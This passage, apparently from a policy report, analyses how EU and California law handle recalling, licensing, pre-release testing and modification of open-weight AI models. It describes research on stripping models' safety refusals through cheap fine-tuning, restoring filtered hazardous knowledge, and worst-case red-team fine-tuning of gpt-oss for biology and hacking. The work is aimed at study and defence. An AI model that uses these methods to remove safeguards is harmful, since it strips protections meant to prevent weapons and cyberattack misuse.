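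It is not publicly known whether the Chinese companies answered. Sending a letter to Beijing is easier than acting against a company that ignores it and has no European assets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider.

### How far SB 53 reaches

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the models it has trained. It doesn't appear to require that the developer be based in California, or to specify when a model from elsewhere enters the local market, as the AI Act does. California courts generally presume that the state's laws don't govern conduct entirely outside it, so the Attorney General would probably have to show a connection to California, most obviously that the developer made its model available to people there.

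The court would also need jurisdiction over the developer. Under the US Constitution, this usually requires that the company deliberately did business in the state and that the case arises from that business. A Texas company that sells API access to Californians would have little chance of getting a California case dismissed on this ground, and a Chinese laboratory with paying customers there might also fail. The outcome would be much harder to predict if the laboratory had only posted free weights on a website available worldwide.

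Unlike EU law, SB 53 does not require a foreign developer to name a local representative. Its maximum penalty is also lower than the EU's, and California would have about as much difficulty as the Commission in collecting it from a company with assets only in China.

California has not yet faced this problem with open models. The largest known Chinese training run crossed the EU's compute threshold but not SB 53's, so the European Commission will probably have to deal with an uncooperative foreign laboratory before California does.

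## Recalling a model whose weights are public

The most drastic step the European Commission can take against a model is to demand its recall. A recall is technically easy if the model runs only on its developer's servers. Anthropic, for example, switched off two models worldwide within hours or days of the US export directive in June 2026. If the weights are public, the developer can close its download page but cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The AI Act also gives the Commission little power over the people who hold those copies.

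### What withdrawal and recall mean

The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from EU product law, under which a manufacturer might withdraw a faulty toaster from shops and recall those already in people's kitchens. The AI Act defines both in *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. For an open-weight model, closing the download page would be a withdrawal, and getting users to delete their copies would be a recall.

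These definitions cover only systems, and the Act does not define the recall of a model. Yet according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may request providers to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A court would probably read "system" in the definitions as "model", because the power would otherwise have no meaning.

Even on that reading, it is unclear whose copies a recall concerns. A company that has downloaded the weights but built nothing with them has a model but arguably not a system, so it may not be a deployer yet. Someone who runs the model at home as a hobby is not a deployer, so a recall might not be aimed at their copy.

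The word "aiming" in both definitions helps open developers. A developer that deletes its files, warns the users it knows and asks hosting companies to remove the model has taken measures aiming at a recall, even if thousands of copies survive. California's vetoed SB 1047 reached a similar result by limiting its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Without such a limit, open developers would be unable to comply, but the limit also means that a developer can fully comply with a recall while people go on using the model.

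### From a letter to a recall

The Commission would normally start with a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* allows independent experts to do this on its behalf. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

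The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported in July that it had 145 employees, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the total at about 125 in October. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

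Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider for three kinds of measure. It can ask the provider to comply with its ordinary duties, such as publishing a training summary. It can ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which requires no prior evaluation as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate.

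Read literally, this would let the Commission demand the recall of a small, exempt open-source model because its training summary was missing. But EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably reject the demand unless the provider had ignored every milder one. A recall is much easier to justify for a model that helps people attack power grids.

Several safeguards slow the process. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model presents a systemic risk, the provider can offer to reduce it, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against its product. The regulation makes an exception for urgent cases, which the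 Commission would probably need for a dangerous open model, since people can make many copies of it in two weeks.

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine under Article 101, with the same maximum as for other violations by model providers.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said at a press briefing on 11 September 2026 that, in extreme cases, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

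Regnier described the Act's wording correctly, but the question was about closed models, which OpenAI can switch off itself. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have requested the recall of any model, so nobody knows how it would handle an open one.

### Following an order from copy to copy

Suppose the Commission demands the recall of a large language model a month after its developer released the weights under the MIT licence. By then, copies exist in at least six kinds of places. The table lists who the authorities could order to act in each place. Several entries are uncertain because no court has ruled on them.

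| Where the copy is | Who can be ordered to act | Legal basis | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's download page and API | The developer | AI Act, Article 93 | Every copy already downloaded |
| A hosting platform such as Hugging Face | The platform, if the file counts as illegal content | National or other EU law, with the Digital Services Act governing the form of the order | Copies on platforms outside the EU |
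| Mirrors, where other people have re-uploaded the file | Probably only the platform | The same | New uploads and file-sharing networks |
| Commercial clouds that sell access to the model | Probably nobody for the model alone, but possibly the provider of a system built on it | AI Act rules on systems | Hosts abroad and rented servers |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | The modifier, if it counts as a provider | AI Act, Article 93 | Most derivatives |
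| Private disks | A company, if it uses the model in a high-risk system | AI Act rules on systems | Almost all private copies |

A recall order is easiest to apply to the developer's own page, but even there it may not remove the model completely. The Commission's powers concern the EU market, so the developer could comply by blocking downloads from the EU and leaving the page open to everyone else. Someone in the EU could still get the file by using a VPN, a service that makes a computer appear to be in another country.

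A recall is harder to impose on hosting platforms because Article 93 applies to providers, and the Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model, not the platform, as its provider. The platform is not a "distributor" either, because the Act's definition covers only those who supply AI *systems*. An authority would therefore have to rely on other laws to act against a platform.

The most relevant law is the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online intermediaries. Under the Act, a hosting service is not liable for illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. National courts and authorities can also order the service to remove illegal content. The Act standardises these orders, but the power to issue them must come from another law.

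The Digital Services Act defines illegal content broadly enough to include information linked to an unlawful activity, so a model that its developer supplies in breach of the AI Act might qualify. The case is weaker for a mirror, because the person who re-uploaded the file did not develop the model and so is not its provider. The Commission's demand binds only the developer, so sharing the same file may break no rule. A platform would probably still remove both copies if the Commission asked, because its terms of service usually allow removal and it would gain little by refusing.

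A cloud company that sells API access to an unmodified model didn't develop the model either. If the company builds a chatbot or another product on the model, it becomes the provider of an AI system, and national authorities can act against it under the Act's rules for systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*, they can restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw a high-risk system if, for example, its provider fails to supply missing technical documentation. But most products built on language models are not high-risk, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

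The developer may have more influence over these clouds than the Commission does. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, so Moonshot could presumably refuse new agreements and end existing ones if their terms allow it. A developer that used the MIT licence can only ask hosts to stop offering the model. The AI Act's open-source exemption therefore favours developers with the least power to carry out a recall. To qualify, they must give up the right to decide who may use and distribute the model, and K3 does not qualify partly because Moonshot kept some of that control.

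It can be unclear whether a recall order covers a model's derivatives, which users make by converting the model to a smaller format, fine-tuning it or merging it with others. A platform that searches for exact copies of the original file will miss all of these, because changing a single number changes the file's digital fingerprint. Hugging Face lets uploaders label a model with the one they started from, so it could find many derivatives that way, but anyone who wanted to hide a derivative could leave the label out. Platforms could also compare the weights themselves, which is slower but harder to evade, since brief fine-tuning changes them only slightly.

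Nobody has a list of the copies on private disks. Soares mentions proposals by US lawmakers for an AI "kill switch", which would let developers suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. A kill switch works for hosted models, but a weights file has no connection to the developer that could carry a shutdown command. A developer could add such a connection to the software that runs the model, but users could remove it or switch to other software.

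### Three models their developers took down

No government seems to have ordered the recall of an open-weight model, but developers have taken models down on their own initiative.

In mid-April 2024, a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and removed it about a day later. The team said it had accidentally skipped a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. By then, others had downloaded the weights, and they uploaded them again. Microsoft had released the largest published version, with 141 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allowed them to do this. Commercial hosts also kept offering that version.

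The company Runway uploaded the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Hugging Face in October 2022 and deleted it in late August 2024 without a public explanation. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until someone gave them a new address. Volunteers put the same weights on another Hugging Face page, and many people already had the file, which is only about four gigabytes. The model can run on an ordinary gaming computer.

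The case for recalling Stable Diffusion 1.5 was strong. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the dataset that supplied the model's training images. They recommended ending distribution, where feasible, of models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. Runway's deletion came eight months later, but it is not known whether the two are connected. The deletion did not end the model's distribution.

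In early November 2025, Google took its open-weight model Gemma off AI Studio, a website where people can try Google's models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use the model through an API and download the weights.

Google's decision may have suited the problem better than a recall would have. The people most likely to ask Gemma about a senator and believe the answer were casual visitors to a website, and Google completely blocked that way of using the model. A company running Gemma on its own servers to sort emails was not contributing to the problem.

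In the other two cases, Microsoft and Runway tried to end the distribution of their models and failed. But they do not appear to have pressed Hugging Face to remove other people's copies, and no authority threatened the hosts. The cases are therefore good evidence that a developer cannot withdraw an open model by itself, but weaker evidence about what an order could achieve if the large platforms cooperated. There are also no reliable counts of how many people stopped using either model.

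### Revoking the licence

A developer that cannot delete the copies might still make them unlawful to use by revoking the licence. A law-abiding company would then have to stop using them, even though they would still work.

California already requires this in some cases. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, has applied since 2 August 2026. Developers of publicly accessible systems that generate images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden, machine-readable label in the output. If they license a system to another company, the contract must require that company to preserve the labelling function. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the function must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The Act does not cover text, so it does not affect most uses of language models.

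This rule conflicts with standard open-source licences. Apache 2.0 describes its copyright grant as "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The MIT licence uses neither word, but it has no revocation clause, and people generally treat it as permanent. Both let users modify what they receive, so someone who removes the labelling function from an image generator does not breach the licence. The developer has no contractual right to end the licence, yet the Act requires the developer to do so within four days.

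Other licences give developers more scope to recall a model. Meta's Llama licences let Meta terminate the agreement if a user breaches it, and the user then has to delete the model. Under the OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the grant is irrevocable, but users are to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, and the licensor may restrict uses that violate the licence. A developer could use a latest-version clause like this one to replace a faulty model, if users knew about the new version and chose to install it.

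To comply with California's rule, developers could also write a licence that ends if the user disables the label. Such a licence would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which guarantees the right to modify a system for any purpose. It might also fail the European Commission's test, unless the Commission accepted the condition as a proportionate safety restriction. If it failed, the developer would have to choose between complying with the Californian rule and keeping the EU exemption.

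Developers also may not own much that they can license. Copyright generally protects human creations, and it is unclear whether it protects weights that an algorithm calculated during training. If it doesn't, the licence binds people only as a contract, and the developer might have nothing to revoke from someone who got the file from a friend and never agreed to any terms.

SB 1000, a bill to amend the AI Transparency Act, would soften the revocation rule but apply it to many more developers. It was awaiting an Assembly vote in late August 2026 and its passage remains unconfirmed. In the version then before the Assembly:

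- the threshold of a million monthly users disappears, so the Act could cover a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned image generator
- the deadline for revoking a licence falls from 96 to 72 hours
- developers have to revoke only the licences of *identifiable* licensees, and have no duty to monitor what licensees do
- the duty to embed a label applies only where it is technically feasible.

The third change would solve most of the practical problem for open developers, who rarely know who has downloaded their models. The conflict would remain when a developer does know, for example because a company announces that it has removed the label from an Apache-licensed model. The bill would also forbid such a company from making copies or modified versions available, but people who already have copies under the same licence could keep sharing them.

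The fourth change creates new uncertainty about whether open developers can legally publish image generators in California. Anyone with the weights can remove the labelling function, so these developers cannot make a label that is hard to remove permanently. The words "technically feasible" probably excuse them from that requirement, since the legislature would presumably have banned open image generators explicitly if it had wanted to.

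A rule already in law may matter more. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer model weights or source code for download to Californians may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that lacks the labels the Act requires. Unlike Article 93, this applies directly to hosting platforms, whatever their size. Someone who wants a model taken down could tell the platform that the labels are missing, and the platform could then no longer claim it didn't know. The rule now affects only models from developers above the user threshold. If SB 1000 removes that threshold, platforms would have to worry about almost every image, video and audio generator they host, and some would probably block Californians or remove models without checking them.

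### Whether a recall is worth ordering

People can keep copies of an open model after a recall, as they did with WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Critics usually object that this makes recalls pointless, but a recall can still reduce harm if most people use the model through a few companies, or give up when it becomes harder to get.

Large models are the best candidates for a recall because most of their users depend on a host. Kimi K3 takes about 31 hours just to download over a 100-megabit connection. If Hugging Face and the seven hosts that OpenRouter listed at K3's release dropped it, most of its ordinary users would probably switch to another model within a day.

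Downloads are also concentrated. In a 2024 study of Hugging Face, Osborne, Ding and Kirk found that 1% of models accounted for 99% of downloads. A regulator could therefore cover most of the site's downloads by watching a small share of its models. But a company can download a model once and use it millions of times, and there appears to be no public figure for the share of open models' use that runs through commercial hosts. It is plausible that a few hosts handle most of the use of models of K3's size, but this is unproven for smaller models.

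Khawam makes a similar point about export controls, which he thinks can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosts are an effective chokepoint for casual users but a poor one for skilled attackers, who can keep a copy of K3 and rent a bare server whenever they need one. If a suitable server costs $50 an hour, a week of continuous use comes to $8,400, which would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group that expects to extort millions. The cloud company might not notice that K3 was running, since it often can't see which programs customers run on rented machines.

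Small models are hard to recall because people can run them on their own computers without a host, and a four-gigabyte file fits on a phone. But much of the harm from image generators comes from large numbers of casual users, whom inconvenience can deter. A recall could keep out newcomers by removing the model from search results and breaking the tools that download it automatically, as happened for a while with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

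Recalls also have a drawback, because the people who obey them are mostly not those who do the damage. If the Commission had recalled GLM-5.2 before Hugging Face needed it to analyse the attack on its systems, law-abiding companies would have deleted it while attackers kept it. Companies choose open models because nobody can discontinue them, and Cornelißen recommends a self-hosted model as a possible fallback in case a closed model becomes unavailable in the EU.

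A recall therefore makes sense when the harm comes mainly from casual use, or from products that depend on a few hosts. It works poorly against a model that helps a small number of skilled people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, since they are the most likely to have kept a copy. Where a recall can work, the EU should let the Commission address its demands to large hosts as well as to the developer, with a right of appeal for both. Under the current Article 93, the Commission can fine a developer that leaves its own download page open, but it has to rely on the goodwill of the hosts through which most people may be using the model.

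## Duties that must be met before release

Since a recall cannot reach the people most likely to misuse an open model, many conclude that legal duties must apply before the developer publishes the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible. Özcan and colleagues want developers to make a model open only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks effectively.

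But weak recalls show only that acting after release achieves little. The value of acting before release depends on whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model and find out in advance what other people could do with it. Researchers have tested both since 2025, with mixed results.

### Which duties survive release

A developer can complete some duties by the release date and keep meeting others afterwards. A few lapse because they depend on control that the developer has given up.

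| Duty | Timing | What an open developer can still do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Select and filter the training data | Complete at release | Filter the data for its next model |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Complete at release | Run more tests, without changing existing copies |
| Document the model and its training | Complete at release | Correct the documents |
| Publish warnings and improved versions | Continues | All of it, but users decide whether to install them |
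| Receive and pass on incident reports | Continues | All of it, if outsiders send reports |
| Monitor how people use the model | Lapses | Monitor its own hosted service |
| Cut off people who misuse the model | Lapses | Ban them from its own hosted service |

The duties that lapse after release are the ones a developer needs most when its tests have missed something. The continuing duties are still worth having because they take little effort to meet, and an incident report can warn defenders even if it does nothing about copies of the model already downloaded.

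Documentation is easy to finish on time but does not by itself make a model safer, so most of the protection has to come from the training data and the tests. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but people have quickly removed these refusals from released models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes Financial Times tests that found this.

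### Filtering the training data

A model that refuses a question may still contain the answer. If the developer removes hazardous material from the data before training, the model may never contain that information, and an attacker has to supply it rather than just get past a refusal.

The main evidence that filtering training data works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford. The team trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data and, for the others, removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and in one version of the filter a second program then checked whether the flagged documents were about hazardous topics. The strictest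 filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. The two-stage version needed less than 1% of the compute used for training.

On the harder of two tests of this knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests, including school and college biology, did not measurably drop. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it soon undid the safeguards added after training. Filtering should therefore also help when users weaken a model by accident.

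O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. They tested only small models that were weaker than others of their size, and they used multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless knowledge, so the results do not show whether filtering would stop a frontier model from helping someone build a weapon. Filtering also does not seem to prevent general tendencies that require no precise knowledge, such as writing abusive text.

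Filtering might work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed individual tokens from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. Both effects grew with model size, but even the largest model had less than a thousandth of Kimi K3's parameters. The study could not show whether the trend continues to that size or applies to knowledge about weapons.

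*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) is less encouraging. It covers models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, which biologists use to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team, which again included AISI researchers, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Larger models normally make better predictions about mutations. With filtering, increasing model size brought only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins but 99% on other proteins, so the filter weakened roughly the abilities it was meant to weaken.

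The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins and recovered almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing. In a footnote, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, if the attacker already had a suitable dataset.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ten thousand steps is many more than other safeguards withstand, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the greater obstacle. The datasets and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material may be harder to put together. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly in public databases. How well filtering protects a model therefore depends largely on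 how hard the missing material is to find, and a law requiring filtering would achieve more if the most dangerous data were also hard to get.

Maiwald and colleagues measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm, so they could not show how much danger their filter removed. They used one family of models and trained each model only once. Recovery took more resources as model size increased, and this could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

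It is also hard to see how filtering training data could keep a model from helping with cyberattacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, because attacking and defending software require much of the same knowledge. A model trained without material on software vulnerabilities would be of little use for fixing them.

### Testing the worst case

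Most developers used to test an open model's safety by checking how often it refused harmful requests. This measures how the model behaves as published, but not what an attacker could turn it into. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, a team there tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

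The team assumed an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to train one version for biology and another for hacking. It also trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without making the model less capable.

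The biology version improved substantially, partly because it now answered the questions. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower than o3 on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The hacking version barely improved. No model in the study, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

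According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used these results to judge whether attackers could bring the model up to the High level and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Its internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High even after this fine-tuning. Another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

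Wallace and colleagues could not establish a true worst case. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, but this errs toward caution because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Their cyber results are already out of date as a guide to open models in general, since K3 completed a whole simulated attack on a company network less than a year later.

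The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable closed model, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology datasets for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini. Halving is much weaker than the removal that O'Brien and colleagues tested, so this result is not good evidence against strict filtering. But it shows that a developer could comply with a vague duty to reduce hazardous data without any measurable effect. A law that requires filtering would therefore have to require evidence that the filter worked.

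### Staged and conditional release

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step. It might begin with selected testers, then offer the model to the public through its own service, and publish the weights last. Until it publishes the weights, it can still decide not to. While hosting the model, the developer can see how people try to misuse it and which safeguards fail. It learns much less about what people could do by altering the weights, so it has to test that itself or give the weights to trusted testers.

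A release is conditional on evaluation if certain test results would stop it. OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss came close to such a condition, although the company wrote the questions, ran most of the tests and made the decision. A law could let a regulator decide which results would stop a release, or have someone other than the developer check them.

Moonshot released K3 in stages, but apparently set no condition for publishing the weights. It offered the model through its own services for about ten days before publishing the weights on 27 July. Its download page had a countdown to that date, and The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* describes the release as fulfilling a promise made at launch. Moonshot does not appear to have given a safety reason for the delay or named any finding that would have extended it. The date did not change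 after the British and American institutes published their cyber results.

The delay still had some value, because defenders learned roughly what K3 could do before anyone could download it. But about ten days is very little time to fine-tune a model of K3's size for several kinds of misuse and test each version. And if the tests had found something alarming, Moonshot would have had to disappoint a public that was watching a countdown. A developer that takes its tests seriously should announce a release date after it has the results.

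Staged release, in which a developer offers a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights, can create a gap in the law. If a duty applies when a model first reaches the market, the hosted launch may trigger it, and the developer may assess a service that has monitoring and filters. The developer later publishes the weights without either. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a separate assessment for the publication of weights. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses it by requiring safeguards that suit the way a developer distributes its model.

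It is also difficult to decide what to compare the model with. If a developer only has to show that its model is not much more dangerous than the best open model already available, a series of small increases can lead to a very dangerous model. For example, five releases that each score three points higher than the last would raise the score by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves. Comparing a model with existing ones helps judge how much harm its release adds, but a law also needs a fixed upper limit.

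### What testers cannot foresee

Critics object that a developer can test a model only with the tools and methods available at the time. After release, other people will find better ways to fine-tune the model, connect it to new software and combine it with other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Tests of the open model alone would not reveal that danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case tests but acknowledges that it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

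Supporters of testing reply that developers do not have to predict every modification. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks them to consider a range of versions that others might make, and treats worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. It also says that ordinary tests of a model's answers give only a lower bound on what the model could do. The gpt-oss study gives some support to this approach. After the main training, the team tried several other ways to improve the model's hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. For that model, at least, the methods known in 2025 seemed unable to improve hacking much further.

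Testing a model before release can reveal a strong reason not to publish it, although a good result does not prove the model safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* is sceptical of restrictions on open models, but still accepts pre-release tests and staged deployment as an initial filter against the most foreseeable harms.

A law should require a safety margin because good results are weaker evidence than bad ones. A model whose worst fine-tuned version barely stays below the limit may cross it once someone builds a better tool. The law should also specify what kind of attacker developers must assume, because a developer free to choose could pass by assuming one with little money and no useful data. Maiwald and colleagues restored their models' abilities for less than $80, while OpenAI assumed a budget in the millions.

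Developers and government institutes can also repeat the tests on published models when better tools appear. Retesting would not change the copies already released, but it would give defenders warning and let developers learn, before the next release, whether the margin had been large enough.

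## Who is responsible after a model is modified or built into a product

A developer's tests and documents cover the model it publishes. Other companies then fine-tune that model or build products on it, and the developer may never know. The EU AI Act makes providers responsible for their models but does not specify when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the changed version. The European Commission addressed this in its 2025 guidelines with a rule based on compute.

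### The one-third rule

The European Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original is a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) if it is any other general-purpose model.

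Take a model that needed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training and uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Its line is at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/5,000 of the line. At the chip speed in the Commission's example and $2 an hour for an H100 chip, this fine-tuning costs about $250, while reaching the line would take about 5 trillion tokens and cost about $1.2 million. Moonshot made a modification this large when it roughly doubled Kimi K2's training compute to make K2.5. Another company that did the same would have become a provider.

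If the modifier in this example could not estimate the original model's compute, the threshold would be 33 times lower, and the modifier would cross it after spending about $37,000. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make it easier for others to become providers by accident. Exempt developers do not have to document their compute, although outsiders can often estimate it.

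The Commission set this rule because it expects a modification of this size to change the model enough that authorities and integrators need new documentation, and to use enough new data to raise copyright questions. For models with systemic risk, it also says the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

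The Commission also wants to spare most companies that adapt models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a spokesperson as saying that many European businesses do not develop their own models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification. Its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. If the original model presents a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the modifier has to notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. A modifier that releases its version on qualifying open-source terms can presumably use the exemption, unless the model presents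 a systemic risk.

The timing of documentation duties is less clear. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, ask what happens when a company substantially modifies an older model whose original provider has until August 2027 to comply. The company might have to document its changes before the original provider has to document the model itself.

### Cheap changes and long chains

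Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to Meta's open Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, to a closed model, so the problem is not limited to open weights.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists this among the weaknesses of such thresholds, and adds that companies can stop just below them or train in ways that need less compute. Yew and colleagues describe a similar tactic under the separate rules for high-risk systems. A company might steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it has not substantially modified the system, even if the effect is the same.

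In principle, the Commission could still act on a modification that uses little compute. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and someone who removes the safeguards from a model with systemic risk has arguably changed that risk significantly. But in its *General FAQ*, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they cross the threshold. A hobbyist who uploads a model with its safeguards removed, for no commercial purpose, would not be a provider in any case.

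Lowering the compute threshold would not help much, because to cover someone who fine-tunes a model on ten examples, the Commission would have to treat practically everyone who fine-tunes a model as a provider. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a review of whether the modification creates or increases risks. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they would count jailbreaking and training on human feedback as substantial modifications, but not minor fine-tuning.

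This test fits the problem better but is harder to apply. A modifier can quickly calculate how much compute it used, but judging how its changes affect risk requires testing and expertise. It is reasonable to require that of a company that sells a modified version of one of the most capable models, but excessive for one that trains a small model to write in its house style.

Small modifications can also add up. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission does not specify whether one company's successive changes count together, and advises companies to keep track of them. The rule is even harder to apply to a chain of companies. If ten companies in turn each fine-tune the previous version with 5% of the original compute, their fine-tuning totals half the original compute, but none of them has come near the threshold.

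The one-third rule also fits poorly with the threshold for systemic risk, which counts all the compute behind a model's weights. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the Act presumes the model has systemic risk. But the second company used only 31% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third rule. The Commission's chapter on modifiers covers only models that already had systemic risk, so it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission about this model.

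Probably nobody has to document modifications that fall below the threshold. Orrick, however, thinks the original provider implicitly remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, and suggests that the provider require its licensees to report modifications, accept audits and cover any resulting fines. A closed developer can negotiate such terms, but an open developer could not impose them without risking the exemption, and it has no contact with most of the people who modify its model.

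Orrick sees an exception to the one-third rule for companies that market the modified model under their own name, which would make them providers. If this applied to every renamed model, the one-third rule would hardly matter, because people usually rename a fine-tuned model when they publish it.

### Substantial modification under SB 53

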